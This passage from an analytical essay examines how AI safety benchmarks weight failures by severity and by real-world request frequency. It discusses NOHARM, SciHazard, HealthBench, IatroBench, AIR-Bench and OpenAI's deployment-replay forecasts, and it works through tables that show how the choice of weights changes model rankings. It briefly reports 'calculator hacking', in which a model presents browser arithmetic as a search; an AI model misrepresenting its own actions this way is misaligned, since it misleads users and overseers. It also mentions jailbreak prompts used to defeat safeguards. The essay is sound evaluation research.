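The harm from errors would be M + I alone. Suppose a system's only error is missing one severe action, with a weight of 24. Its F1 is 0.67 if the appropriate actions it recommends have a total weight of 24, and 0.95 if their total weight is 216, although the patient faces the same omission in both cases.

Wu and colleagues then average over cases, counting each case equally, so severity affects the weights within a case but not between cases. If a case has only one appropriate action, a system that misses it scores zero on that case, whether the omission is mild or severe.

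Wu and colleagues liken the F1 score to PSI 90, the patient safety composite of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which combines measures of hospital safety using weights for both volume and harm. NOHARM also weights by harm, but it does not weight cases by how often they occur.

NOHARM also reports the share of cases with a potentially severe error, which ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent across models, compared with 37 percent for a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. These figures depend on the boundary between moderate and severe harm, but not on the weights of 8 and 24. However, they leave out all moderate and mild errors, and a case with several severe errors counts the same as a case with one.

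### The severity of the request and of the answer

A weight attached to an item assumes that every failure on it is equally bad. But a model may agree to explain how to make a nerve agent and then produce nothing that anyone could use. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, therefore score the request and the answer separately. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and scores each response by

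H × R × (E + N)/8.

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E rates how executable the answer is, and N rates how much dangerous knowledge it adds to what is already public, each from 1 to 4. The last factor therefore lies between one-quarter and one, so a completely useless answer to a level-5 request scores 1.25, more than the maximum of 1 for a level-1 request.

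The five levels draw on safety-engineering standards and international control lists, which may well justify their order. But the formula also relies on the ratios between the level numbers. Level 3 covers serious legal violations and harm to individuals, while level 5 covers catastrophes. Two fully usable and novel answers at level 3 together score 6, and one such answer at level 5 scores 5. Two plans to hurt an individual therefore count as worse than one plan for a catastrophe, which few people would accept.

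The same problem affects comparisons between groups of models. Li and colleagues report that deep research agents, which search for and combine sources on their own, had a mean score 32.3 percent higher than standard language models, meaning that the agents did worse on the benchmark's scale. The percentage would change if the levels had severities of, say, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so it does not show that the agents' answers would do 32 percent more harm.

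Adding E and N is another choice about weights. A highly novel answer that nobody could carry out still gets five-eighths of the maximum for its request. If an answer has to be both usable and novel to increase the danger, multiplying E and N would be more suitable. Under E × N/16, the same answer would get only a quarter of the maximum.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, includes severity in its scoring of each response. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a study that used HealthBench to evaluate a medical assistant, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A response gains points for correct or helpful content and loses points for misinformation and harmful suggestions. Its score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive points available, or zero if the total is negative.

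Because benefit and harm share one scale, two helpful statements worth 5 points each can offset a harmful suggestion worth −10. The effect of that suggestion also depends on the rest of the marking scheme. It removes a third of the maximum score when 30 positive points are available and all of it when only 10 are. Once a response's score reaches zero, further harmful suggestions don't lower it. The score summarizes the overall quality of the advice reasonably well, but a reader can't tell from it how much harm the advice would do.

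If points are whole numbers, the 10-point limit also means the worst harm can count at most ten times as much as the mildest, compared with 24 times in NOHARM.

### When severity weights change little

Elaborate severity weights sometimes have almost no effect on the score. The difference between the severity-weighted failure rate S and the ordinary failure rate p is the covariance across items between severity and failure, divided by the mean severity:

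S − p = cov(s, x)/s̄ = ρ × CV × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between severity and failure, CV is the standard deviation of the severities divided by their mean, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. The two rates are close if failure is nearly uncorrelated with severity or if the severities hardly vary.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a question-answering system on 150 questions about UK building rules. Questions related to life safety had a weight of 3, those related to compliance or property risk had a weight of 2, and general questions had a weight of 1. Across 97 runs under various conditions, weighting raised the error rate by an average of about 4 percent in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 30 to 31.2 percent. In 87 of the 95 runs with detailed records, the confidence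 interval for the change included zero.

The increase could have been at most about 17 percent, and only if every error fell on a life-safety question. The limit is low because 93 of the 150 questions had the top weight of 3, so the average weight was 2.57 and the ratio could not exceed 3/2.57. Weights of 24, 8 and 1 on the same questions would have raised the limit to about 36 percent.

By the formula, the relationship between severity and error was weak. The weights have a CV of 0.23, so for a system that errs on a third of the questions, a 4 percent increase corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.12.

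Unreliable labels may partly explain why severity weights seem unimportant. When the weights were assigned again without looking at the originals, they matched on 91 of the 150 questions. Giving every question a weight of 3 would have matched 93. Random errors in severity labels weaken any correlation between severity and failure.

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, reports what looks like stronger evidence. The benchmark has 60 medical scenarios and scores omission harm, meaning the harm from leaving out information the user needs, from 0 to 4. Each scenario also has a weight for its clinical stakes, mostly 4 for emergencies, 2.5 to 3.5 for other medical problems, and 1 for control cases in which caution is the right response. Three of the main hypotheses hold with both raw and weighted scores:

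- Models leave out important information.
- They leave out more when a patient asks than when a doctor does.
- An automatic judge underrates these omissions.

The weights could hardly have overturned these findings. Gringras notes that the patient's and the doctor's versions of a case always have the same weight, so weighting cannot change which version has the worse omission. The first hypothesis requires omission harm to exceed a fixed threshold, and Gringras also notes that no weight is below 1, so weighting cannot lower the scores.

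A better test of the weights is whether they change the models' ranking. The next table shows each model's weighted average of the published scenario scores. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which has missing scores and many empty responses.

| Model | Mean omission harm, equal weights | Mean omission harm, clinical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
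| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.30 | 2.28 |

The order stays the same, and no score changes by more than about 0.03. The weights have a CV of only 0.27, so a large change was unlikely. But the order is less secure than it looks in the table. DeepSeek did better than Mistral on emergencies, and raising the emergency weights from 4 to about 6.4 would put DeepSeek ahead. That would treat an emergency as roughly twice as serious as a medication problem, which is not an extreme view. The gap between the two models is probably too small to matter, since most scenarios have only one scored response per model.

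Whether severity weighting changes the ranking of two models depends on how the gap between them correlates with severity. The order changes when one model fails mostly on the severe items and the other does not, as with A and B.

The correlation can also be negative. Developers may train their models hardest to refuse the most dangerous requests, while most models readily answer mild ones, such as those for legal advice in SORRY-Bench. Severity weighting would then make models look safer than their unweighted failure rates do. It would also make the score less precise, since a few severe items would have most of the total weight.

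### Whose judgement sets the ratios

The schemes above rely on very different judges. A single physician set IatroBench's weights. For SciHazard, three language models voted on the severity of each request, and human experts decided only the cases the models could not settle. NOHARM used a panel of 29 physicians, but most of the specialists came from academic medical centres. The panel was told to consider only medical harm to the patient, so a needless scan that costs a patient thousands of dollars counts as harmful only to the extent that it is medically risky.

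High agreement among raters can hide large differences in weight. Wu and colleagues report that the three physicians agreed on 95.5 percent of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings count as agreeing if they fall within three adjacent points, so 7, 8 and 9 qualify, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm and have weights of 1, 8 and 24. To guard against exaggeration, NOHARM treats an error as severe only if all three physicians rate it as severe, so one dissenting physician can reduce its weight from 24 to 8.

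Experts agree more when they rate responses on narrower questions. Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate responses to 173 requests. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.57 for a single rating of overall harm, 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for novelty. Li and colleagues think the raters weighted usability and danger differently in the overall rating. Separate ratings remove this disagreement from the data, but the formula then gives them equal weight, which is only one way to settle a question on which the experts seem to have disagreed.

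The wording of the scoring rule can matter more than who applies it. In one IatroBench scenario, a patient running out of a sedative asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule but suggested other ways to get help. One set of scoring instructions led to an omission score of 2 out of 4. Another set caps the score at 1 for any response that offers at least one practical way forward. Two physicians and an automatic judge all gave such a refusal 0 under that second set.

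Language models from different developers give different severity scores even with identical instructions. Gringras found that Google's models gave the lowest omission scores and Anthropic's the highest, about half a point above Google's, with OpenAI's in between. The scores in the table above come from Claude Opus 4.6, which graded its own responses and those of competing models.

Groups may disagree about how severe a harm is because they hold different values, rather than because some are mistaken. Yu and colleagues note that demographic groups can differ systematically in how harmful they consider the same scenario, and argue that evaluators should treat these differences as information about whose values a benchmark reflects. Averaging the groups' ratings hides the differences.

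The average can also depend on the arbitrary choice of which failure serves as the unit. Suppose one rater thinks a self-harm failure is as bad as a fraud failure, and another thinks it is nine times as bad. The average of 1 and 9 is 5, which is above the break-even ratio of 2, so model B ranks as safer. If the evaluator instead asks how bad fraud is relative to self-harm, the same opinions become 1 and 1/9. Their average is 5/9, which makes self-harm only 1.8 times as bad as fraud, so model A ranks as safer. A geometric mean makes self-harm three times as bad as fraud either way, so model B ranks as safer, but neither rater holds that view. Scoring the models separately with each rater's ratio shows that the first rater should prefer A and the second B.

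## What does weighting by frequency of use measure?

Unlike severity weights, frequency weights are proportional to how often people make each type of request in real use. They don't reflect how bad each failure is.

### Replacing the benchmark's mix with the real one

Let bₖ be category k's share of the benchmark's prompts and qₖ its share of the harmful requests that a deployed model receives. The expected failure rate on a real harmful request is Σ qₖfₖ, which is what the bank and the helpline calculated. An evaluator who has the result for each prompt can get the same figure by giving every prompt in category k the weight

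wᵢ = (1/n)(qₖ/bₖ).

The ratio qₖ/bₖ corrects for a benchmark that has too many or too few prompts of type k. For the helpline, the ratio is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5 for self-harm and 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for fraud, so one self-harm prompt counts as much as 36 fraud prompts.

Most real requests are harmless, and an organisation may want to know the failure rate across all requests. This rate is Σ πₖfₖ, where πₖ is the prevalence of category k, meaning its share of all requests. If one in 500 of the bank's requests is harmful and model A fails on 5.45 percent of those, it responds unsafely to about 11 in every 100,000 requests. At a million requests a month, the bank should expect about 109 unsafe responses. This assumes that the model never responds unsafely to a harmless request. If the number of harmless requests doubled and the number of harmful ones stayed the same, the failure rate would almost halve,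 but the number of unsafe responses would not change.

When a category has no prompts in the benchmark, bₖ is zero and, as Huang noted, reweighting can't supply the missing results. An evaluator can still bound the true rate. Suppose 5 percent of the bank's harmful requests concern money laundering, which the benchmark doesn't cover, and the earlier figure of 5.45 percent holds for the rest. The covered requests contribute 5.2 percentage points and money laundering could add 0 to 5 more, so the bank's true rate lies between 5.2 and 10.2 percent. Dropping the missing category and rescaling the others gives 5.45 percent again, but this assumes the model handles money laundering as well as it handles everything else.

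A benchmark can have an uneven mix of prompts even if its makers didn't match the mix to real use. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how a Singapore government agency tests its own chatbots. They suggest that the number of prompts can differ between risks because the differences may reflect how common and how severe the risks really are. If a category is large, then, a reader can't tell whether the benchmark's makers thought the risk was common or severe, and so can't tell what the average score estimates.

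Prevalence is also a property of the deployment rather than the model. Goh and colleagues point out that an application with a poor score may still be fit to release, since measures such as requiring users to log in can make attacks less likely. Such measures lower the prevalence πₖ without changing fₖ.

### Refusal rates multiplied by prevalence

Few organisations know their prevalences πₖ before release, so an evaluator may use prevalences from another source. Yu and colleagues take them from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and multiply each category's prevalence by the share of its AIR-Bench 2024 prompts that a model did not refuse. The table shows their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, with the last column converted to a rate per 100,000 queries.

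| Category | Refusal rate | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model refuses more than 80 percent of requests in every category, but the estimated number of failures differs between categories by a factor of about 1,000, mostly because some kinds of request are much more common than others. The failure rate on sexual content is nine times the rate on self-harm, while requests for sexual content are 119 times as common.

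Sexual content has 86 percent of the weight among these four categories and accounts for 90 percent of the expected failures. The weighted total therefore mostly measures how the model handles sexual content, and it can rank models differently than their average refusal rates do. A self-harm failure would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as a sexual content failure for the two categories to contribute equal expected harm.

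Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and claim only that even rough prevalences change how a reader should interpret the scores. That seems right, because when categories differ in prevalence by a factor of 100, errors of a factor of two or three would hardly change the interpretation.

They also carry one estimate through to money. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of HarmBench's copyright requests when the evaluators embedded them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Yu and colleagues multiply this rate by four other factors:

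- the share of WildChat queries that follow a jailbreak pattern, about 1 percent
- 3.65 million queries a year, for a service with 1,000 daily users
- the share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit, about 0.2 percent
- damages of about $31,600 per case.

The resulting expected liability is roughly $10,000 a year. The 1 percent includes jailbreaks unrelated to copyright, and the damages figure is a typical award, which is well below the average.

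When an evaluator multiplies by the number of users as well, the result may no longer describe the model. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet the estimated harm from the GPT model was about 14 times as high, largely because the calculation assigns ChatGPT 59 percent of teenage users and Claude 3 percent. A public health agency deciding which company to approach first needs the harm estimate, but a school choosing between the two models should ignore it.

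### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

The main weakness of frequency weighting is that the weights correct the mix of categories but not the prompts within them. Let gₖ be the model's failure rate on the real requests in category k. The reweighted estimate is then wrong by

Σ πₖ(fₖ − gₖ),

and better estimates of the prevalences can't remove this error. It can be large, because people who write safety benchmarks usually look for prompts on which models fail.

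OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8 percent of GPT-5.5's responses to a set of difficult prompts about harassment were unsafe. In a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 percent of the model's turns would violate the harassment policy, a rate about 320 times lower. OpenAI built the difficult set from cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning.

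*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the hard prompts with traffic recorded after release. The figures below are for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Category | Unsafe on hard prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 turns in production |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
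| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |

The columns differ for two reasons. The production rate counts all turns, most of which are unrelated to the category, and the real requests in the category are mostly easier than the test prompts. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each. Multiplying by prevalence would correct only for the first.

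For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, no choice of prevalence could make the failure rate on the hard prompts match the rate in production. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts in either category, so its weighted failure rate is zero at any prevalence, but both kinds of failure occurred in real use. Earlier models had no failures on the extremism prompts either, so those results did not indicate that the production rate would rise from 0.8 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

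The data also allow a rough test of Yu and colleagues' method. Three of their categories have close counterparts in the table. For each, one can multiply its prevalence in WildChat by GPT-5.4's failure rate on hard prompts and compare the result with the rate in production.

| Category | Estimated per 100,000 | Measured per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 397 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 8.0 | 39.0 |
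| Self-harm | 0.65 | 3.7 |

The estimates put the categories in the right order but are off by a factor of about four to six. Two of them are too low, which is surprising because hard prompts should exaggerate the failure rate. One reason may be that definitions and users differ between the sources. Another may be that WildChat's prevalences measure how common requests about hate or self-harm are, while OpenAI's graders counted all unsafe responses, whatever the request. The production rate therefore includes hateful replies to innocent questions, which no benchmark category covers.

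### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator with access to real conversations can avoid both problems by testing the new model on them directly. Williams and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated grader labels the response for each type of misbehaviour.
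4. The share of responses with a given label becomes the forecast for that type.
5. After release, the same graders label real traffic, which shows how good the forecast was.

The sample already matches the proportions of real use, so the ordinary mean gives each category the right weight. The prompts within each category are also real.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the production results, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. Across the releases studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15.

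The replay was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a type of failure would become more or less common. Among the 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard prompts in 7, about as many as random guessing would. In the one case that both got wrong, failures on sexual content fell between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the hard prompts and in the replay, but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns in production.

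Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each rate for GPT-5.4 would stay where it had been for the previous model. This forecast took much less work than the replay and did almost as well. The replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but on the study's planned measure it was no better on average. Its advantage appeared where rates changed most, in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about those cases, but nobody can tell in advance which they are.

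The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The results should have matched production, but the biggest errors appeared in this test too. They came mostly from differences between the test environment and the live product, such as how tools behaved, rather than from using the previous model's conversations. If the test environment had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

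Errors of this kind make it unsafe to compare forecasts from different versions of the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sixth of the 56 forecast for GPT-5.5. The gap may reflect changes to the simulation, which were so large that OpenAI considers the earlier estimates not comparable with later production rates. To compare the models, OpenAI ran both through the new simulation, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. Disallowed content was about as frequent overall in the two models, but the rate for sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent.

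### Private logs, drift and users who adapt

Usually only the developer can replay its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which any outside auditor could use. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time. Replaying WildChat is more demanding than multiplying by its prevalences, because the model has to respond to the actual messages. The result is encouraging for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but 64 percent is not much better than guessing for an auditor choosing between models.

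OpenAI's sample is also narrower than its traffic. It leaves out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that reaches the models through the API, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If the bank uses a model through the API, OpenAI's forecasts don't cover its requests. The bank would learn more from a few thousand of its own customers' messages.

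Even a developer's full logs record only past use. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the live product, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). The team drew its conversations from a long period and later concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

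Users also change their requests in response to the model, so two models may not receive the same mix. Suppose one model receives 1,000 scam requests a month and fails on 10 percent of them, while a laxer model fails on 20 percent and receives 2,000 because users have learned that it is laxer. The laxer model then produces 400 unsafe responses a month, compared with 100 from the stricter one. A comparison with fixed weights would rate the laxer model as twice as unsafe, although it produces four times as many unsafe responses.

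Rephrasing refused requests lowers the failure rate per request. A user who is refused four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt adds five harmful requests and one failure to the logs. The failure rate is then 20 percent per request but 100 percent per user. If the model had complied with the first request, both rates would have been 100 percent. An organisation that cares how many people obtain harmful help should therefore count people or conversations instead of messages.

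Replaying single responses can't show either effect, because the users in the logs were talking to the previous model. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the models it compared were similar. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a step change in model capabilities, when people would start making requests that no earlier log contains.

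### Repeated runs and the volume of requests

Frequency also matters for a single prompt. Thousands of customers may send a bank's chatbot nearly the same question, and the model may answer it safely most of the time but not always. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from reliability engineering, in which engineers run a component over and over under stress to see how often it fails. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) runs the same prompts many times and at several temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. If each response fails with probability p, then among N responses

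expected failures = Np, and the chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 responses, on average, to a question that the bank receives 1,000 times a month. The bank should expect an average of one failure a month, and the chance of at least one in any given month is 63 percent. An evaluator who runs the question three times has a 99.7 percent chance of seeing no failure.

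Broadwater tested about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, first with three runs each at temperature zero and then with many more. Models with similar scores after three runs could have substantially different failure rates after many. But the failures included gibberish as well as harmful answers, so part of the difference may reflect general reliability rather than safety.

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that responses are independent. Broadwater treats this as an approximation because conditions on the server can affect many responses at once. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on this assumption. If a faulty update causes failures in bursts, the bank still averages the same number of failures over the years, but it has more months with none and a few with many.

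Running each prompt more times hardly changes the average over a large benchmark. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts 5 times each and, separately, 150 times each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses was 7.50 percent with 5 runs and 7.54 percent with 150, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Many runs are worthwhile when one prompt carries a large weight, as a very common question does, or when a single failure would be serious.

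The doubling may partly reflect mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with a human rater on 80 percent of a sample of 200 responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would flag at least one response for 14 percent of prompts whose 150 responses were all safe. The same problem affects production estimates, where the rates are far lower. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, it adds 10 false failures per 100,000 turns, which is more than the measured rates for extremism and self-harm combined.

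### Failures too rare to count

Rare catastrophes barely affect a frequency-weighted score, even when an evaluator knows their rate exactly. Suppose one request in a million asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, and two models differ only in that one always helps and the other always refuses. Their scores differ by 0.1 failures per 100,000 requests. The forecast increase in sexual content from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is about 20 per 100,000, or 200 times as large. Multiplying by severity can make the pathogen difference the larger one, since most people would consider helping with a pathogen far more than 200 times as bad. The comparison then depends on a severity ratio, which is hard to choose.

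In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the rate. A random sample will probably contain no catastrophic failures at all, and the question becomes how high the true rate could still be. If each of n independent responses fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

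If a model gives 100 responses without a failure, an evaluator can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 3 percent. To lower that bound to one in a million, the evaluator needs about 3 million responses without a failure. That rate might still be too high for a company whose model answers 100 million messages a day, because it would mean 100 failures daily.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound further assumes that the responses come from the population in question. Running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each gives 3 million responses, but they support a bound of one in a million only for those 1,000 prompts.

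Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than ruling out a known one, because auditors may overlook a single strange response. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 production turns and assumed that their audit would catch any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types, they could rule out only those that occur more than about once in 35,000 turns. If the same sample contained no failures of a known type, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on that type's rate at one in 233,000. OpenAI says its replay can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for those.

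Oversampling the dangerous requests and then correcting for it is much more efficient than random sampling, and Williams and colleagues suggest it as a next step. Suppose one message in 100,000 concerns a particular weapon. A random sample of 3 million messages contains about 30 of these, and even if the model handles all 30 safely, its failure rate on them could be as high as about 10 percent. If the evaluator instead tests 3,000 prompts about the weapon and sees no failures, the upper bound on that rate falls to 0.1 percent. Multiplying this bound by the prevalence limits such failures to one in 100 million messages. Random sampling would need 300 million messages to establish the same limit.

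The multiplication is valid only if the 3,000 prompts resemble what people who want the weapon would write, and such people choose their wording to get past the safeguards. This method also covers only failures that somebody thought to test for. The random sample is weak evidence about each rare danger, but it can reveal a danger that nobody had listed, as OpenAI's audit of simulated conversations would have done with calculator hacking.

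## How much do rankings change in practice?

Most of the reversals so far involved two invented models, and the differences between real models may be less likely to reverse a ranking. The best check is to apply several sets of weights to the same published results and see which models change places.

### Seven models scored four ways

Yu and colleagues list refusal rates for 20 models in the four AIR-Bench 2024 categories that they match with WildChat prevalences. The next table converts these to failure rates for the seven models that refused most often on the whole benchmark. All seven date from 2024, so the figures help show how weights affect results but are weak evidence about current models. AIR-Bench gives ambiguous responses a middle score, but the refusal rate includes only full refusals, so ambiguous responses count as failures here.

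| Model | Self-harm | Hate and toxicity | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.0% | 6.7% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.2% | 4.9% | 19.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.8% | 10.8% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.2% | 14.6% | 30.6% | 27.4% |
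| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.6% | 14.0% | 34.7% | 31.8% |

Difficulty weights are proportional to the seven models' mean failure rate in each category, and frequency weights are proportional to the WildChat prevalences. For severity, suppose for illustration that a failure on self-harm or violence is eight times as bad as a failure in the other two categories. The four methods distribute the weight very differently.

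| Weighting | Self-harm | Hate and toxicity | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Difficulty | 8.9% | 17.2% | 40.5% | 33.4% |
| Severity | 44.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 44.4% |
| Frequency | 0.7% | 2.0% | 85.8% | 11.4% |

The table below shows the resulting scores, with each model's rank in brackets. The last column is the expected number of failures per 100,000 queries of all kinds, calculated by multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence and adding the results.

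| Model | Equal | Difficulty | Severity | Frequency, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.9% (1) | 13.3% (1) | 8.1% (1) | 1,162 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.4% (2) | 14.0% (2) | 9.1% (2) | 1,278 (2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.9% (3) | 20.1% (4) | 10.9% (3) | 2,000 (5) |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% (4) | 18.9% (3) | 15.7% (5) | 1,368 (3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.9% (5) | 22.3% (5) | 16.0% (6) | 1,974 (4) |
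| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.7% (6) | 24.3% (6) | 15.7% (4) | 2,053 (6) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24.0% (7) | 28.5% (7) | 23.8% (7) | 2,336 (7) |

Claude 3 Opus ranks as safer than Llama 3 8B under equal and severity weights, but less safe under difficulty and frequency weights. Llama does better in only one category, sexual content, where its failure rate is 11.4 percentage points lower. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when sexual content gets 37 percent of the weight. Its weight is just above that level under difficulty weighting and far above it under frequency weighting.

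Combining frequency with severity can restore the original order, but only if the severity ratio is large. Per query, Opus is expected to produce 0.0066 more failures than Llama on hate and sexual content together, and 0.0003 fewer on self-harm and violence together. Opus ranks as safer only if a failure on self-harm or violence is more than about 21 times as bad as one on hate or sexual content. With the illustrative ratio of 8, Llama stays ahead. Someone who thinks the right ratio is between 10 and 50 can't choose between the two models from these figures.

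The models at the top and bottom of the table are much less affected. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo keep their places under all four weightings, and only four of the 21 pairs change order. In 12 of the pairs, one model does at least as well as the other in every category, so no weights could put the other ahead. Some of the changes in the middle are also fragile. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranks ahead of Llama 3 8B by less than a tenth of a point under severity weighting, and would fall behind if the severity ratio were 6 instead of 8.

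Yu and colleagues state that their prevalence calculation preserves model rankings, which is true within each category because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence. Rankings can change when the categories are summed, which they don't do. Across all 20 models, switching from equal to frequency weights reverses the order of 10 of the 190 pairs, for a Kendall's tau of 0.89. An early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo moves the most, dropping from tenth place to thirteenth.

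Opus's 2.2-point lead over Llama under equal weights could be due to chance. The published rates are consistent with 90 prompts on self-harm and 288 on sexual content. If the prompts and the two models' results are independent, sampling error in those two categories alone gives the lead a standard error of about 1.3 points. Llama's lead under frequency weights is about three standard errors. The reversal is therefore better described as a near tie that becomes a clear lead for Llama when sexual content dominates the score.

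Choosing these four categories is also a weighting decision, because it gives the rest of AIR-Bench no weight. Across the full benchmark, Opus refuses 84.4 percent of requests and Llama refuses 70.9 percent. That 13.5-point lead is about six times the lead on the four categories.

### Reweighting public leaderboards

The largest set of comparable results comes from Huang, who reweighted five public leaderboards of AI agents. The leaderboards test capability rather than safety, but their published records are often more detailed than those of safety benchmarks. On SWE-bench, Huang weighted the 12 code repositories equally instead of by their share of the 500 tasks. The largest change in a score across 134 submissions was 12.0 percentage points.

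First place also changed. Two submissions had tied for first at 79.2 percent on the original mix of tasks. With equal repository weights, a system that had solved 78.8 percent of the original tasks came first with 78.0 percent, and one of the two former leaders scored 76.8 percent. The 95 percent intervals for these two new scores overlap almost completely, at about 69 to 85 percent and 69 to 83 percent.

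Huang then compared all 45 pairs in the original top ten. A pair counted as resolved only if the interval for the difference excluded zero and the difference was at least 2 points. Five pairs had a stable winner, one was sensitive to the change of weights, and 39 were unresolved. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

Reweighting changed the gap between the two submissions by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs and by at least 5 points in seven. In most cases, the data don't show which system is better under either set of weights. But many of the changes are larger than the original leads, so a reader who looked only at the new ranking might conclude that the weights had reversed many of the old results.

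Weighting repositories equally also makes the scores less precise. The former leader's interval is about as wide as it would be for an ordinary mean of 130 tasks. A benchmark of 500 tasks can therefore be too small to give precise scores for a different mix of tasks, even if it is large enough for its own.

The other four leaderboards varied.

| Leaderboard | Weights made equal across | Largest change in a score | Unresolved pairs |
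|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, top ten | Repositories | 12.0 points (all submissions) | 39 of 45 |
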